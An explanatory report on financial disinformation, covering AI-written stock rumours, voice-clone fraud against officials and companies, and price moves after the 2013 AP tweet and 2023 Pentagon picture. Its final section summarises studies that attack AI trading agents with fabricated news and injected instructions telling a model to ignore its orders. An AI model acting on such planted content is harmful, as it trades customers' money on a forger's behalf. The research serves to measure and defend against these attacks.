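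*“AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌”* (2026), in the business newspaper 第一财经, explains that the fines were so large because Chinese securities law sets a minimum of 200,000 yuan even when the gain is trivial. Ban asked for leniency, arguing that a machine had written the text and there was no intent to mislead. The regulator answered that someone with an influential account should have foreseen the harm. Police in Sichuan also punished a woman who had used AI to write a 3,000-character article that misrepresented stock-market policy. She had no trade to protect and wanted the advertising income from page views, a motive that barely existed when an article of that length took an afternoon to write.

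Volume is more useful to a forger when the recipient accepts every submission. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an example from 2019 (Bateman, 2020). A Harvard student trained a text generator on old public comments about government rules and used it to submit 1,001 new comments on a real proposal. These accounted for more than half of the 1,810 comments the agency had received before he withdrew them. The project cost under $100. But agencies give more weight to comments from organisations they know, so a thousand comments from invented citizens may have less influence than one from a real trade association.

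### Cloned voices

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials since April. Many of the targets were also current or former officials. By December the FBI had found activity going back to 2023, with impostors posing as members of Congress and as White House, Cabinet-level and state officials, according to its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). The FBI did not name the officials.

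The impostor typically opens with a text message and almost immediately asks to move to an encrypted app such as Signal. There he discusses something the target knows well, such as trade or security negotiations, or offers a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. He then asks for something, such as money, a copy of a passport or an introduction to a colleague. He may also ask for an authentication code that lets him copy the target's contact list, which gives him his next targets.

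This is the clearest evidence that forgers tailor messages to one recipient, though the FBI does not say whether AI helps with the research or only with the voice, or how many people believed the messages. The impostors have continued for years, so they presumably gain something from it, but nobody has published a success rate.

More is known about fraud against companies, because they can count their losses. In 2019 criminals apparently cloned the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded a British subordinate, who recognised "his boss' slight German accent and the melody of his voice", to wire $243,000. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after fraudsters deceived an employee with a false video meeting, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. In November 2026 American prosecutors charged three men over an alleged $129 million fraud against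 businesses around the world. Prosecutors say the gang used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers (International Business Times UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud* (2026)). No court has tested those charges yet.

People cannot rely on their eyes and ears to detect a fake. The FBI tells the public to look for distorted hands, odd shadows and a lag in the voice, but warns in the same notice that a cloned voice can sound "nearly identical" to the real one. Fake text is even harder to detect. When the Harvard student asked people to separate his synthetic comments from real ones, they could not. Bateman also cites experiments in which a substantial minority of viewers believed a fabricated video even after researchers explicitly warned them that it was fake.

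Those experiments date from 2020 or earlier, and the fakes have improved since. The experiments also made fakes easier to spot than they are in real life, because participants knew they might encounter some. An accountant who hears the boss's voice on a bad line has no such warning and will probably blame any oddness on the connection.

Asking a question that only the real person could answer is a better way to detect an imitated voice than listening closely. In 2024, a Ferrari executive received a call from someone imitating a colleague and asked about a book the colleague had recommended. The caller did not know the answer, and the fraud failed. The FBI's more useful advice is to agree on a secret word with relatives and to call back on a number found independently. Better voice imitation doesn't weaken these checks, because they test what the caller knows or which phone he holds.

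### A forecast from 2020

Bateman wrote his paper after a meeting with more than thirty experts from finance, technology and regulation, who disagreed sharply about the danger. Some expected synthetic media (his term for anything AI generates, from text to video) to damage trust across the financial system, while others thought the subject was overblown. Because there was hardly any data, he worked through ten scenarios. In each, he took an existing crime, imagined how AI might improve it, and asked whether criminals would have reason to use AI for it.

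Four of the scenarios involve "narrowcast" media, which a criminal sends privately to one target, such as a cloned voice on the phone to a payroll officer. The other six involve "broadcast" media aimed at the public, such as a fabricated video of a chief executive admitting insolvency. Bateman concluded that neither kind seriously threatened financial stability in mature, healthy economies. To do so, synthetic media would have to be "orders of magnitude more powerful" than older methods of deception. He expected it to harm individual people and companies instead, and thought that emerging markets and countries already in a financial crisis were more vulnerable. He predicted that many criminals would stick with "cheapfakes", such as a genuine photograph with a false caption.

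He was right that private fraud would be the main problem, but he seems to have underestimated how far it would go. He thought cloned-voice calls were a tool for skilled criminals, because somebody had to plan each call and type the words during it. He thought automating the calls would be "a complex and novel undertaking". Software has since removed much of that work. In the same period, the largest known losses have grown from $243,000 to Arup's $25 million, and to far more if the New York charges are proven.

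His forecast for markets has held so far. He called the 2013 hijacking of the AP's Twitter account the "high watermark" of market-moving disinformation, and no documented AI forgery has matched it since, including the fake 2023 picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. Forgers have also kept using cheap methods, as he expected, such as a web address for the false Walmart release and an $8 verification tick for the Eli Lilly post.

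This record deserves only limited confidence. Bateman counted no US incident like the AP hijacking in the seven years after it. AI could double the frequency of an event that rare, and several years without one would still be likely. He also limited his reassurance to healthy economies, and nobody has yet seen a good forgery appear during a banking crisis. The financial industry sounds more worried than he did. A working group of FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information on threats, described deepfakes as "a potent emerging threat" in *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024).

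In one of Bateman's scenarios, a forger leaks a fake recording of a private conversation, such as central bankers worrying about inflation or the Saudi and Russian oil ministers bargaining over quotas. Older forgers could hardly have made one. A false announcement is fairly easy to deny, since the supposed issuer can say that it issued nothing, but a fake private conversation is much harder to deny. There is no register of private remarks to check, so the victims have to rely on their reputation, and some have little credibility. The same technique can fabricate remarks by a soldier, as somebody did with a Pakistani general in 2025. People who know about such fakes can also dismiss a real recording as fake.

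### A bank run in a survey

In February 2025 two British firms, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications agency Fenimore Harper, tried to quantify one of Bateman's scenarios, the malicious bank run. They used generative AI to make false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was unsafe, and showed them to people in the UK.

In a poll of 500 people, 33.6 percent said they were "extremely likely" to move their money after seeing AI-generated fake news, and another 27.2 percent said they were "somewhat likely" to, according to Tech Monitor. Roughly 80 percent said they would probably share it (ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks*, 2025).

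The researchers then used these answers to estimate how much money people would withdraw. They projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their deposits. At an average balance of £8,267 each, that comes to £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if people also passed the rumour on. Their best-known estimate is that £10 of advertising could shift as much as £1 million. They based it on average deposits, the price of advertisements and an estimate of how many people would see them, according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs* (2025).

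The survey shows that AI can produce a bank rumour that ordinary people find alarming. The evidence for the £1 million estimate is much weaker. People can tell a pollster that they would move their money without having to do it. The respondents had also been asked to look at the material, whereas most people scroll past an advertisement without reading it. The figure of 405 is about two thirds of the share who gave either answer, so the researchers seem to have allowed for some people not following through, but that reduction makes little allowance for everyone who would never notice the advertisement. A customer with £8,267 in a British bank also had a state guarantee covering the whole sum, and some respondents would have remembered this, or heard it from the bank, before they moved anything.

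The answers also cannot show how much AI mattered, because the published figures include no comparison with a second group shown the same rumour in a version written by a person. Bateman doubted that AI was necessary. A forger could take an old photograph of a queue outside a foreign bank and say that it was taken that morning.

Bank runs can happen quickly. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in 24 hours in 2023. But that bank was in real trouble, and Bateman found that online rumours usually stem from real problems, even when they exaggerate them. The OECD, which keeps a database of AI incidents, pointed out that the British study described no actual bank run (*AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns*, 2025). Revolut's head of financial crime called such an event unlikely but possible, which seems about right. The study also advised banks to invest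 in disinformation specialists, a recommendation close to its authors' own line of work.

### Realism or borrowed authority

Many researchers worry most about realism and scale. *(Generative) AI and Disinformation* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2025) describes how language and image models let people produce highly realistic content quickly and in bulk, and how this can distort public debate and undermine trust. Bateman adds that people believe and remember pictures more readily than words. A good enough video might also spread without the forger having to break into a news agency's account.

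In past market forgeries, the apparent source has mostly mattered more than the quality of the forgery. The AP forgery was one line of text that anyone could have typed. It worked because it came from the AP's account, and better writing or a video would have added little. The false Lucent release, which had only a message board behind it, moved the price far less than the Emulex release did. Woolcott had a chatbot, a bank letter and a Boston accent but no channel, and Sun's 17 articles had hardly any readers. A forger targeting the public still seems to need borrowed authority, which is hard to get and which AI doesn't directly supply. That could change if more readers are AI systems, which may not weigh a source the way a trader does.

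Private calls are different because the voice itself identifies the caller. An employee who hears the boss has no account name or letterhead to check and would feel foolish asking for one. A realistic voice clone therefore gives a forger the boss's authority in a way that a realistic press release cannot give a company's. The losses have come from private calls, and a forged order to an official or an officer would also come that way.

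A cloned voice may also help a forger gain control of a public channel. The FBI has warned that impostors ask for authentication codes, which can let them take over accounts. A forger who used a minister's cloned voice to get such a code from a press officer could then publish a false one-sentence statement from the ministry's real account.

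## How false news moves prices, and why most of the move reverses

At 1.07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. American share prices fell by nearly 1 percent in about two minutes and recovered fully within ten. This is still the best-known case of a forged message moving a whole market, and both the fall and the recovery need explaining.

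### The AP tweet

According to The Conversation, the intruders probably got the password through phishing emails that AP staff had received a few hours earlier, which trick people into handing over a login. Twitter was only then introducing multi-factor authentication. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that backed the Syrian government, claimed responsibility.

The S&P 500 stood at about 1,578 when the tweet appeared, up 1 percent on the day. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market-data firm Nanex, told Fortune (2013) that the tweet went out at 1:07:50 p.m. The first high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, reacted 15 seconds later. By 1:10 p.m. the index had fallen to 1,563.03, as Wang, Kisling and Lam reported in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (2013). Gold and US government bonds, which investors buy when frightened,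 rose. Share indices in Canada and Brazil slipped too.

Within 60 seconds, Twitter users were asking whether the tweet was true, according to research quoted in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022). On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, the broker Jonathan Corpina phoned a client who worked two blocks from the White House. The client was looking at the building and saw nothing wrong. Within a few minutes, the AP had told other news organisations that the report was "bogus", and the White House had confirmed that Obama was fine.

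Wang and colleagues say the index recovered within three minutes of its low. According to the AP's report, which Dawn published as *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, the Dow Jones index had regained all its losses by 1:18 p.m. The S&P 500 closed at 1,578.78, almost exactly its level before the tweet.

The often-quoted figure of $136 billion is the index's 0.93 percent fall multiplied by the total value of its shares, about $14.6 trillion, as International Business Times explains. Traders exchanged more than 620,000 contracts in the most popular future on the index between 1:09 and 1:12 p.m., according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013). Each contract was worth $50 per index point, so together they covered about $49 billion of shares.

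### The picture of the Pentagon

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared a picture of black smoke beside a large pale building, claiming that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was probably AI-generated. ABC News traced it to a post at 8.42 a.m., 48 minutes before the stock market opened, from an account that had a verification tick and described itself as a news organisation. Saliba (2023), in *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion go viral*, could not confirm that this was the first post.

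Many investors saw the picture only after trading had begun. By then more prominent accounts were repeating it, including @BloombergFeed, a lookalike with a paid tick and no connection with Bloomberg, and the real account of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which had more than three million followers. The S&P 500 was down 0.26 percent four minutes after one prominent user's post, according to Snopes (2023). *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023) puts the fall at 0.3 percent. The dip lasted about ten minutes. CNN (2023) reported that the index was above Friday's close again by 10.11.

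The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10.30, according to PolitiFact. Share prices had recovered at least a quarter of an hour earlier. Investors had other grounds for doubt by then. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events from public sources, pointed out that nobody else had posted a picture, a video or an eyewitness account (Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon were probably created by AI* (2023)). The building in the picture also didn't look much like the Pentagon.

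Some accounts of the damage were also false. The Kobeissi Letter, an investment newsletter, tweeted that the index had fallen 30 points and that the picture had caused a "$500 billion market cap swing", and WSB-TV (2023) repeated the claim. With the index near 4,190, a 0.3 percent fall would be about 13 points, or roughly $100 billion in share value.

The AP tweet moved the index about three times as far as the picture did, although it contained no evidence. Gautam Dhingra, who ran a hedge fund in Chicago, thought the AP's name explained the fall. "If that tweet had come from me, the market would not have crashed," he told Reuters. The comparison is imperfect, because an injured president is worse news than smoke near an office building, and the AP tweet came eight days after the Boston Marathon bombing, when another attack seemed plausible. Still, it fits the Emulex and Lucent forgeries,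 in which the more trusted channel produced a much larger fall.

### From the first sale to the rebound

In 2013 several companies sold news in a form that trading programs could use. RavenPack scored each item from zero to 100 according to how good or bad it was for the companies mentioned. Many programs simply counted positive and negative words. Rich Brown, who ran Thomson Reuters' service, told the AP that "explosions" or "Obama" alone would not have triggered selling, but that adding "White House" made a combination even the slowest computer would detect. His service excluded Twitter because it contained too much noise. AI trading agents, which use a large language model to read the news and decide their own trades, can also act on one false tweet, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026).

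Once somebody starts selling, the price depends on who is willing to buy. The buyer is often a market maker, a firm that offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. A market maker loses money if the people selling to it know something it doesn't. Manoj Narang, the head of the high-frequency firm Tradeworx, saw a sudden surge in trading messages that afternoon and told his traders to send fewer orders. He told Businessweek in *How Many HFT Firms Actually Use Twitter to Trade?* (2013) that a firm like his holds back when "something is up that you don't know about". Paul Sacks, a gold trader, withdrew all his offers for the same reason, and neither man needed to believe the tweet, or even read it, to react as he did.

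Their withdrawal reduced liquidity, the amount that can be bought or sold at once without moving the price much. Suppose buyers are bidding for 10,000 shares at $50.00 and another 10,000 at each five-cent step below. Somebody who sells 10,000 shares gets $50.00 a share. If nine tenths of the bids at each price disappear, the same sale uses up the bids at ten prices, and the last shares sell for $49.55. The price has fallen by 0.9 percent, the size of the drop in April 2013.

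The lower price then set off stop-loss orders, which several traders blamed for deepening the fall. The fall wasn't large enough to trip any circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses trading when prices move by a set amount.

Buyers come back when they doubt the news or see a bargain. Rick Fier, a trading director at Conifer Securities in New York, bought shares while prices were falling and sold none. Market makers also return once they understand what has happened, and as their bids reappear, very little buying is enough to raise the price.

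### Machines or people

Fier was sure that computers had done the selling. "No human believed the story," he said. Joe Saluzzi, a critic of high-speed trading, thought programs might have sold in response to the tweet itself. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) stated as fact that a keyword-reading program had begun the selling, perhaps at a small firm. But it also said that regulators had not identified the firm, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that a program started the selling.

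Hunsader thought that people sold first. Most algorithms respond within milliseconds, while 15 seconds is plenty of time for a person to read twelve words and press a key. He thought the programs followed the human selling, perhaps faster because they had already processed the bad news. The 15-second gap supports his explanation but doesn't prove it, because a program might also have waited for other accounts to repeat the tweet, or for prices to move, before it sold.

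Few firms seem to have let Twitter drive their trading directly. RavenPack's chief executive had heard from clients that a handful did, and called them irresponsible, but could not name one. The data company Gnip sold the complete stream of tweets to more than a dozen large hedge funds, but that doesn't show that any of them traded on it unfiltered. Some programs looked for confirmation from other verified sources or checked where tweets were coming from. Rogow reports that when these programs found no confirmation, automatic kill switches stopped them from trading, so they missed the crash entirely.

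*Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, by Karppi and Crawford, is the fullest academic treatment of the event, but it can't establish who sold because it studies what commentators and analysts wrote. Many of the analysts blamed high-frequency traders who took signals from social media. Karppi and Crawford caution that the speed of the crash and the secrecy of the algorithms make it difficult to determine cause and effect.

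Records of individual orders could show how high-frequency traders reacted to the false AP tweet, but no published study appears to have used them. The closest study is *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, which covers 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes without any false news. It examined every transaction in the main S&P 500 futures contract and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This is hard to reconcile with the common claim, repeated after the AP tweet, that all such firms left the market in 2010. Narang and Sacks certainly pulled back in 2013, but we can't tell from two traders' recollections what the others did.

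The Pentagon picture is some evidence against a purely mechanical reaction. It had been on Twitter for 48 minutes when the market opened at 9.30, and a program that sold at the first mention of an explosion would have sold then. Prices fell only when larger accounts shared the picture. The most likely explanation for both cases is that a few people or programs started the selling and automated trading made it faster and deeper.

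### Belief and the size of the fall

A simple model relates the fall in price to how far traders believe the news:

fall = probability believed × loss if true

If traders think a real attack would lower the market by 5 percent, and that the report has a one in five chance of being true, the price should drop by 1 percent. Nobody knows how far a real attack would have lowered the market in either case, so the table uses the actual falls to estimate how likely traders thought each report was to be true, under three different assumptions about the effect of a real attack.

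| Case | Actual fall | Probability if a true report would cost 3% | If 5% | If 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP tweet, 2013 | 0.93% | 31% | 19% | 9% |
| Pentagon picture, 2023 | 0.3% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

On any of these assumptions, traders as a group thought both reports were probably false, even when prices were lowest. Patrick O'Hare, an analyst at Briefing.com, noticed the same thing about the Pentagon picture. He told AFP that the decline did not match how bad the news seemed (The New Arab's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023)).

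The true probabilities were probably even lower. The model treats every sale as a judgement about the news, but stop-loss orders sell automatically, and each sale moved prices further because market makers had withdrawn. The model also assumes that all traders share one belief, although a fall of 1 percent could come from everybody believing the report a little or from a few sellers believing it completely while most people did nothing.

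In this model, prices can also recover before anyone issues a denial. Suppose traders first gave the AP's report a 20 percent chance of being true, and a real explosion at the White House would produce a second, independent report within a minute nine times out of ten. If a minute passes without one, the chance that the first report is true drops to about 2.4 percent (0.02 divided by 0.82). If a true report would lower prices by 5 percent, the justified fall shrinks from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. The lack of a second report is strong evidence against an event that thousands of people would have witnessed, but much weaker evidence against a claim about a regulator's decision or a company's accounts, which only a few insiders can see.

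### When it pays to act before checking

A trader who thinks a report is probably false may still be right to sell on it. Call the probability that it is true *p*, the loss if true *L*, and the fall so far *f*. By selling now, the trader avoids the rest of the fall, *L* − *f*, if the report is true. If it is false, the trader has sold *f* too cheaply and will have to pay the full price to buy back. Acting before checking pays when the expected gain from speed exceeds the expected cost of error:

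*p* × (*L* − *f*) > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose a fund holds $10 million in shares that will fall by a total of 5 percent if a report is true. When the price has fallen by 0.2 percent, selling saves the fund $480,000 if the report is true and costs it $20,000 if it is false, so the fund should sell if it sees more than a 4 percent chance that the report is true. Once the price has fallen by 0.9 percent, selling saves $410,000 or costs $90,000, and the threshold rises to 18 percent. The earliest sellers therefore need very little confidence in the report, and the confidence needed grows as the price falls.

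The inequality simplifies to *p* × *L* > *f*, so selling continues until the fall equals the probability times the loss, as in the belief model. The inequality assumes that a trader who stops to check will miss the whole fall. A broker with a client two blocks from the White House could check with a phone call, gave up much less by waiting, and so had less reason to sell without checking.

*False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals* (Dugast and Foucault, 2014) models this choice formally. An asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 1 or 0, so its price starts at 0.5. Speculators receive a signal about the asset's value. With probability θ the signal is right, and otherwise it is noise. Speculators who have paid for fast equipment can trade on the signal at once. The others spend the first round of trading finding out whether it is genuine, and trade in the second.

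If the fast speculators sell heavily enough for a market maker to recognise it, bad news lowers the price to (1 − θ)/2, where θ is the chance that the news is true. With θ at 0.2, the price falls from 0.5 to 0.4, reflecting a 20 percent chance of losing 0.5. If the news turns out to be false, every speculator who knows this buys, including those who had just sold, and their buying tends to push the price back to 0.5. An outsider might mistake this pattern for manipulation, but nobody in the model is manipulating the price.

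In this model, each fast speculator expects to earn θ/2 × (1 − *s*) in the first round. Here *s* is the size of the fast traders' combined orders relative to the largest order that ordinary investors might place, and it is also the probability that a signal moves the price. More traders buy speed until the expected profit just covers its cost. If speed costs 0.1, nobody buys it when θ is 0.2 or lower. When θ is 0.4, *s* is 0.5, and when θ is 0.8, *s* is 0.75, provided enough speculators follow the news to begin with.

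A very reliable source therefore seldom causes a false price move but is the most dangerous to forge, which is consistent with Dhingra's remark about the AP's name. At a θ of 0.4, 60 percent of signals are noise and half of those move the price, so 30 percent of all signals cause a false move. At a θ of 0.95, only 4 percent do. But a noise signal from the more reliable source has a 79 percent chance of moving the price, and moves it more than twice as far as one from the less reliable source.

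Evidence from ordinary trading fits the predicted reversal. Dugast and Foucault cite research by von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa on news that RavenPack had wrongly labelled as highly relevant to a company. Prices moved in the direction of the news and then reversed in less than 120 seconds. The model also predicts that as fast trading gets cheaper, these brief crashes will become more common but prices will become more accurate overall, because even an unreliable signal contains some information and fast trading brings it into prices sooner. By the same reasoning, slowing everybody down would make prices less accurate.

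### The tariff pause that came two days early

Share prices had been falling since 2 April 2025, when President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and by Monday 7 April investors were desperate for good news. That morning a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that "the president is gonna decide what the president is gonna decide", according to Fortune (2025).

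The earliest post NBC News found that turned this into a definite statement came from Hammer Capital, an X account with a paid tick and fewer than 700 followers. At 10.11 a.m. it wrote that, according to Hassett, Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. A minute or two later an account called Walter Bloomberg repeated the claim to 850,000 followers. That account has no connection with Bloomberg News, but it mostly copies the company's headlines, and many traders relied on it. CNBC then showed the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. By then a trader might have counted four sources for a claim that traced back to one post.

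American share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10.08 and 10.18, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The White House called the report of a tariff pause "fake news", prices fell again, and the S&P 500 ended the day down 0.2 percent (Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025)). Like the mistaken post about the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, the report seems to have been an error and not a forgery. Axios attributed it to one person's misreading of Hassett.

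The ten-minute window begins three minutes before the first known post. There may have been an earlier post that nobody has found, or prices may have begun to rise for some other reason before the headline gave people an explanation. CNBC's account is consistent with the second possibility. It said that its staff were chasing news of the market's moves when "we aired unconfirmed information in a banner". Traders who can't explain a price rise are readier to believe a rumour that would explain it, and the rumour then pushes the price higher.

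This case also allows a rare estimate of the "if true" half of the belief model, because the news soon came true. On 9 April Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries other than China, and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5 percent. If the whole $2.4 trillion was a rise caused by the headline, it amounted to roughly 5 percent of the American market's value, which implies that traders gave the report about an even chance. That is far more than they gave the AP tweet. The estimate is rough, since investors who had bet on falling prices were also rushing to buy back shares. But the higher figure makes sense, because a pause was plausible, people wanted to believe in it, and nobody could check the report by direct observation.

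### United Airlines and the slow recovery

The index recovered within minutes in 2013 and 2023, but a single company's shares can take much longer. On 10 December 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* published an article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company. On Sunday 7 September 2008, the article appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. The page did not give the article's 2002 date, and a Google News program indexed it as new.

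Nobody had forged anything, but the effect was the same as if somebody had. The next morning an employee of a financial information company, searching for recent bankruptcies, sent a summary to the Bloomberg service at around 10.53. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstruct what followed:

| Time, 8 September 2008 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
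| 10.53 a.m. | Summary sent to Bloomberg | $11.85 |
| 10.57 | Sharp fall begins | |
| 11.00 | Lowest price | $3.00 |
| 11.03 | Headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11.07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11.16 | Bloomberg carries United's denial | Halted |
| 12.30 p.m. | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| 4.00 | Market closes | $10.92 |

The price had climbed from $3 to about $8 before the halt and the denial. Anyone who opened the article could have found a clue in it, since it gave United's share price as 97 cents. If traders expected a bankrupt United to be worth about that much a share, the fall to $3 implies, on a rough use of the belief model, that they put the probability of bankruptcy at about 81 percent. They surely weren't that confident, and the withdrawal of buyers probably explains much of the difference. An order-level study by Lei and Li, summarised by Carvalho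 and colleagues, found that investors sent aggressive orders to several exchanges at once during the sharp moves, and that trades became more frequent but no larger.

United closed 11.2 percent below the previous day's price, a bigger loss than Emulex's 6.5 percent on the day of its hoax in 2000. To measure how much of United's loss the false story had caused, Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the price would have been without it. They used six months of trading, in 15-minute intervals, to measure how United's shares usually moved with the S&P 500, an index of airline shares and the price of oil. They then used the movements of those three after 8 September to estimate United's price, and compared the estimate with the actual price.

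For the rest of that week the shares traded on average 19 percent below the estimate, and at times 25 percent below. They returned to it only on the seventh trading day, long after every interested investor had learned that the story was six years old.

The paper tests several explanations. If frightened traders had abandoned the shares, trading should have been thin and the gap between buying and selling prices wide, but volume was if anything higher than usual and the gap soon returned to normal. If investors had lost confidence in the quality of news about United, its share price should in theory have swung more than usual, but after the first day it didn't. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank, collapsed the following Monday, but allowing for the health of American banks made almost no difference to the estimate.

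Such tests can't easily rule out the possibility that the false story reminded people of a real danger. United had been bankrupt before and was losing money in 2008, and an investor who watched the price fall to $3 may have thought harder about whether it could happen again. The result also calls for some caution because it comes from a single company in one of the most turbulent months in financial history. The three factors explained only about 40 percent of the usual movement in United's shares, so other bad news about the airline could have affected the price that week.

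Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways also fell, although the article wasn't about them. They were down between 25.6 and 31.8 percent at their lowest and closed between 2.5 and 5.3 percent down. Together with United, the four airlines ended the day worth over $500 million less than on the previous trading day. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, the effects on the four lasted just as long as those on United.

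### Who loses when the index ends level

The $136 billion fall in share values on 23 April 2013 was a paper loss, and most owners of American shares neither traded nor noticed. But money did pass from people who sold at the low to those who bought from them. At the low, a futures contract was worth about $750 less than before the tweet. If all 620,000 contracts had traded at that price, the sellers would have lost about $465 million to the buyers. The actual transfer in these futures must have been well below this, since few contracts can have traded at the lowest price, but the estimate leaves out shares, bonds and other assets.

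Investors with stop-loss orders were among the most likely to lose money, and traders who had borrowed to make large bets were also exposed. Art Nolan, a futures broker in Chicago, said a trader who had bet the wrong way could lose "three months of your income in a matter of minutes". Hunsader told Fortune that such crashes ruin nobody but leave "a lot of paper cuts". He thought slow-moving mutual funds also lost money, in amounts too small for any saver to notice.

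Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, thought high-frequency traders had probably made money as prices fell and again as they rose, but he gave no figures (Chilton (2013), in *Meltdown Moments*). In Dugast and Foucault's model, fast traders who sell on a false signal lose money on that sale. They accept that loss because acting quickly is profitable when the news is true. The winners on such a day would be people who bought near the bottom, like Fier, whether or not they used a computer.

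False news can also hurt honest companies by making their share prices respond less to true news. In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner studied articles on investment websites that the SEC had found to be paid promotion disguised as independent analysis. After the SEC's investigation became public, investors reacted less to all articles on those websites, including the genuine ones. The effect was strongest for small companies owned mostly by individuals, which depend on these sites to reach investors.

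## AI trading agents that act on fabricated news

Nobody has established whether trading programs started the selling after the AP tweet. In 2026, however, retail brokers began letting customers hand their trading to AI agents, which are designed to act on news. Researchers have started to measure how easily fabricated news can influence these agents' trades.

### From a headline to an order

Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena of Texas A&M University examined 15 academic systems in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). They count a program as a trading agent if it combines several kinds of market data with a language model's reasoning, and produces both trades and a written explanation of them.

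The simplest agents send the model a single request. A script collects a stock's recent prices, statistics calculated from them, the account's cash and holdings, and the latest news. It passes these to the model with a standing instruction, for example to follow trends. The model returns, in a fixed format, whether to buy, sell or hold, how many shares, and at what prices to take a profit or cut a loss. The script then sends the order to the broker. Wang and Saxena built an agent like this in 130 lines of code.

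Larger systems divide the work among several models or keep a memory of what they have read, so a false report can have delayed effects. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an altered headline enters an agent's memory on the first day and leads to purchases on the third and fifth.

Older news-reading algorithms followed written rules, so their owners could list in advance what would make them sell. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, and the reasons it gives for a trade may not be the real ones. But it can handle far more kinds of news. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that GPT-4, with no special financial training, could read headlines well enough to match the market's first reaction on about 90 percent of days.

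*Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, an earlier study from IBM Research, describes simulated attacks on three simpler programs that predicted share prices from tweets. An imaginary $10,000 portfolio fell to $7,000 over two years without any attack, and to $3,800 with one. The researchers doubted that anyone used those programs directly for trading.

### Access through retail brokers

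In May 2026, Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, announced that customers could connect outside AI agents to its platform. An agent can spend only what the customer deposits in a separate account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Customers would be notified of each trade but would not have to approve it first (InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*).

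Robinhood (2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts by 29 September. That day the company introduced agents inside its own app. Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026) that millions of users will be able to have an agent and choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have also opened their platforms to agents.

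These figures count people with access, and many of their agents may not trade on news. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the built-in agents ask for approval before each trade unless the customer turns this off, and the option to run them continuously is "coming soon". The company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, and customers bear the losses. Approval gives customers a chance to check the news, but it adds no protection if they simply trust the agent's recommendation.

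### A forger who can only post

In October 2026 Wang and Saxena published *Fake News, Real Crashes*, which tests what a forger could do to an AI trading agent with only a public social media account and without knowing the agent's model or instructions. Their agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, and traded 15 American stocks using historical data.

For each stock, the researchers recorded the agent's decision on the ordinary news, then added a fabricated item and ran the agent again. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. The experiments covered about 10,000 decisions. In 150 repeat runs without a fabricated item, the decision never changed, so chance variation in the model's answers cannot explain the results.

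Fabricated news changed 62 percent of the trading agent's decisions in 3,750 runs. Injected instructions, which tell a model to ignore its orders or claim authority over it, changed 14 percent in 3,000 runs. A quarter of those instructions concerned tools the agent didn't have, and excluding them raises the figure to 16 percent. The gap probably exists because an instruction to abandon the trading strategy conflicts with the agent's orders, while a false report is the kind of information those orders tell it to act on. A model that resists injected instructions may still be easy to deceive with false news.

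False reports of one concrete event worked most often (79 percent), and vague claims about investors' mood worked least often (51 percent). Two of the false reports, both about misconduct by senior executives, changed the decision on every stock in every run. In another 990 runs with 22 kinds of invented event, 87 percent of the successful forgeries led to the trade the forger would have wanted.

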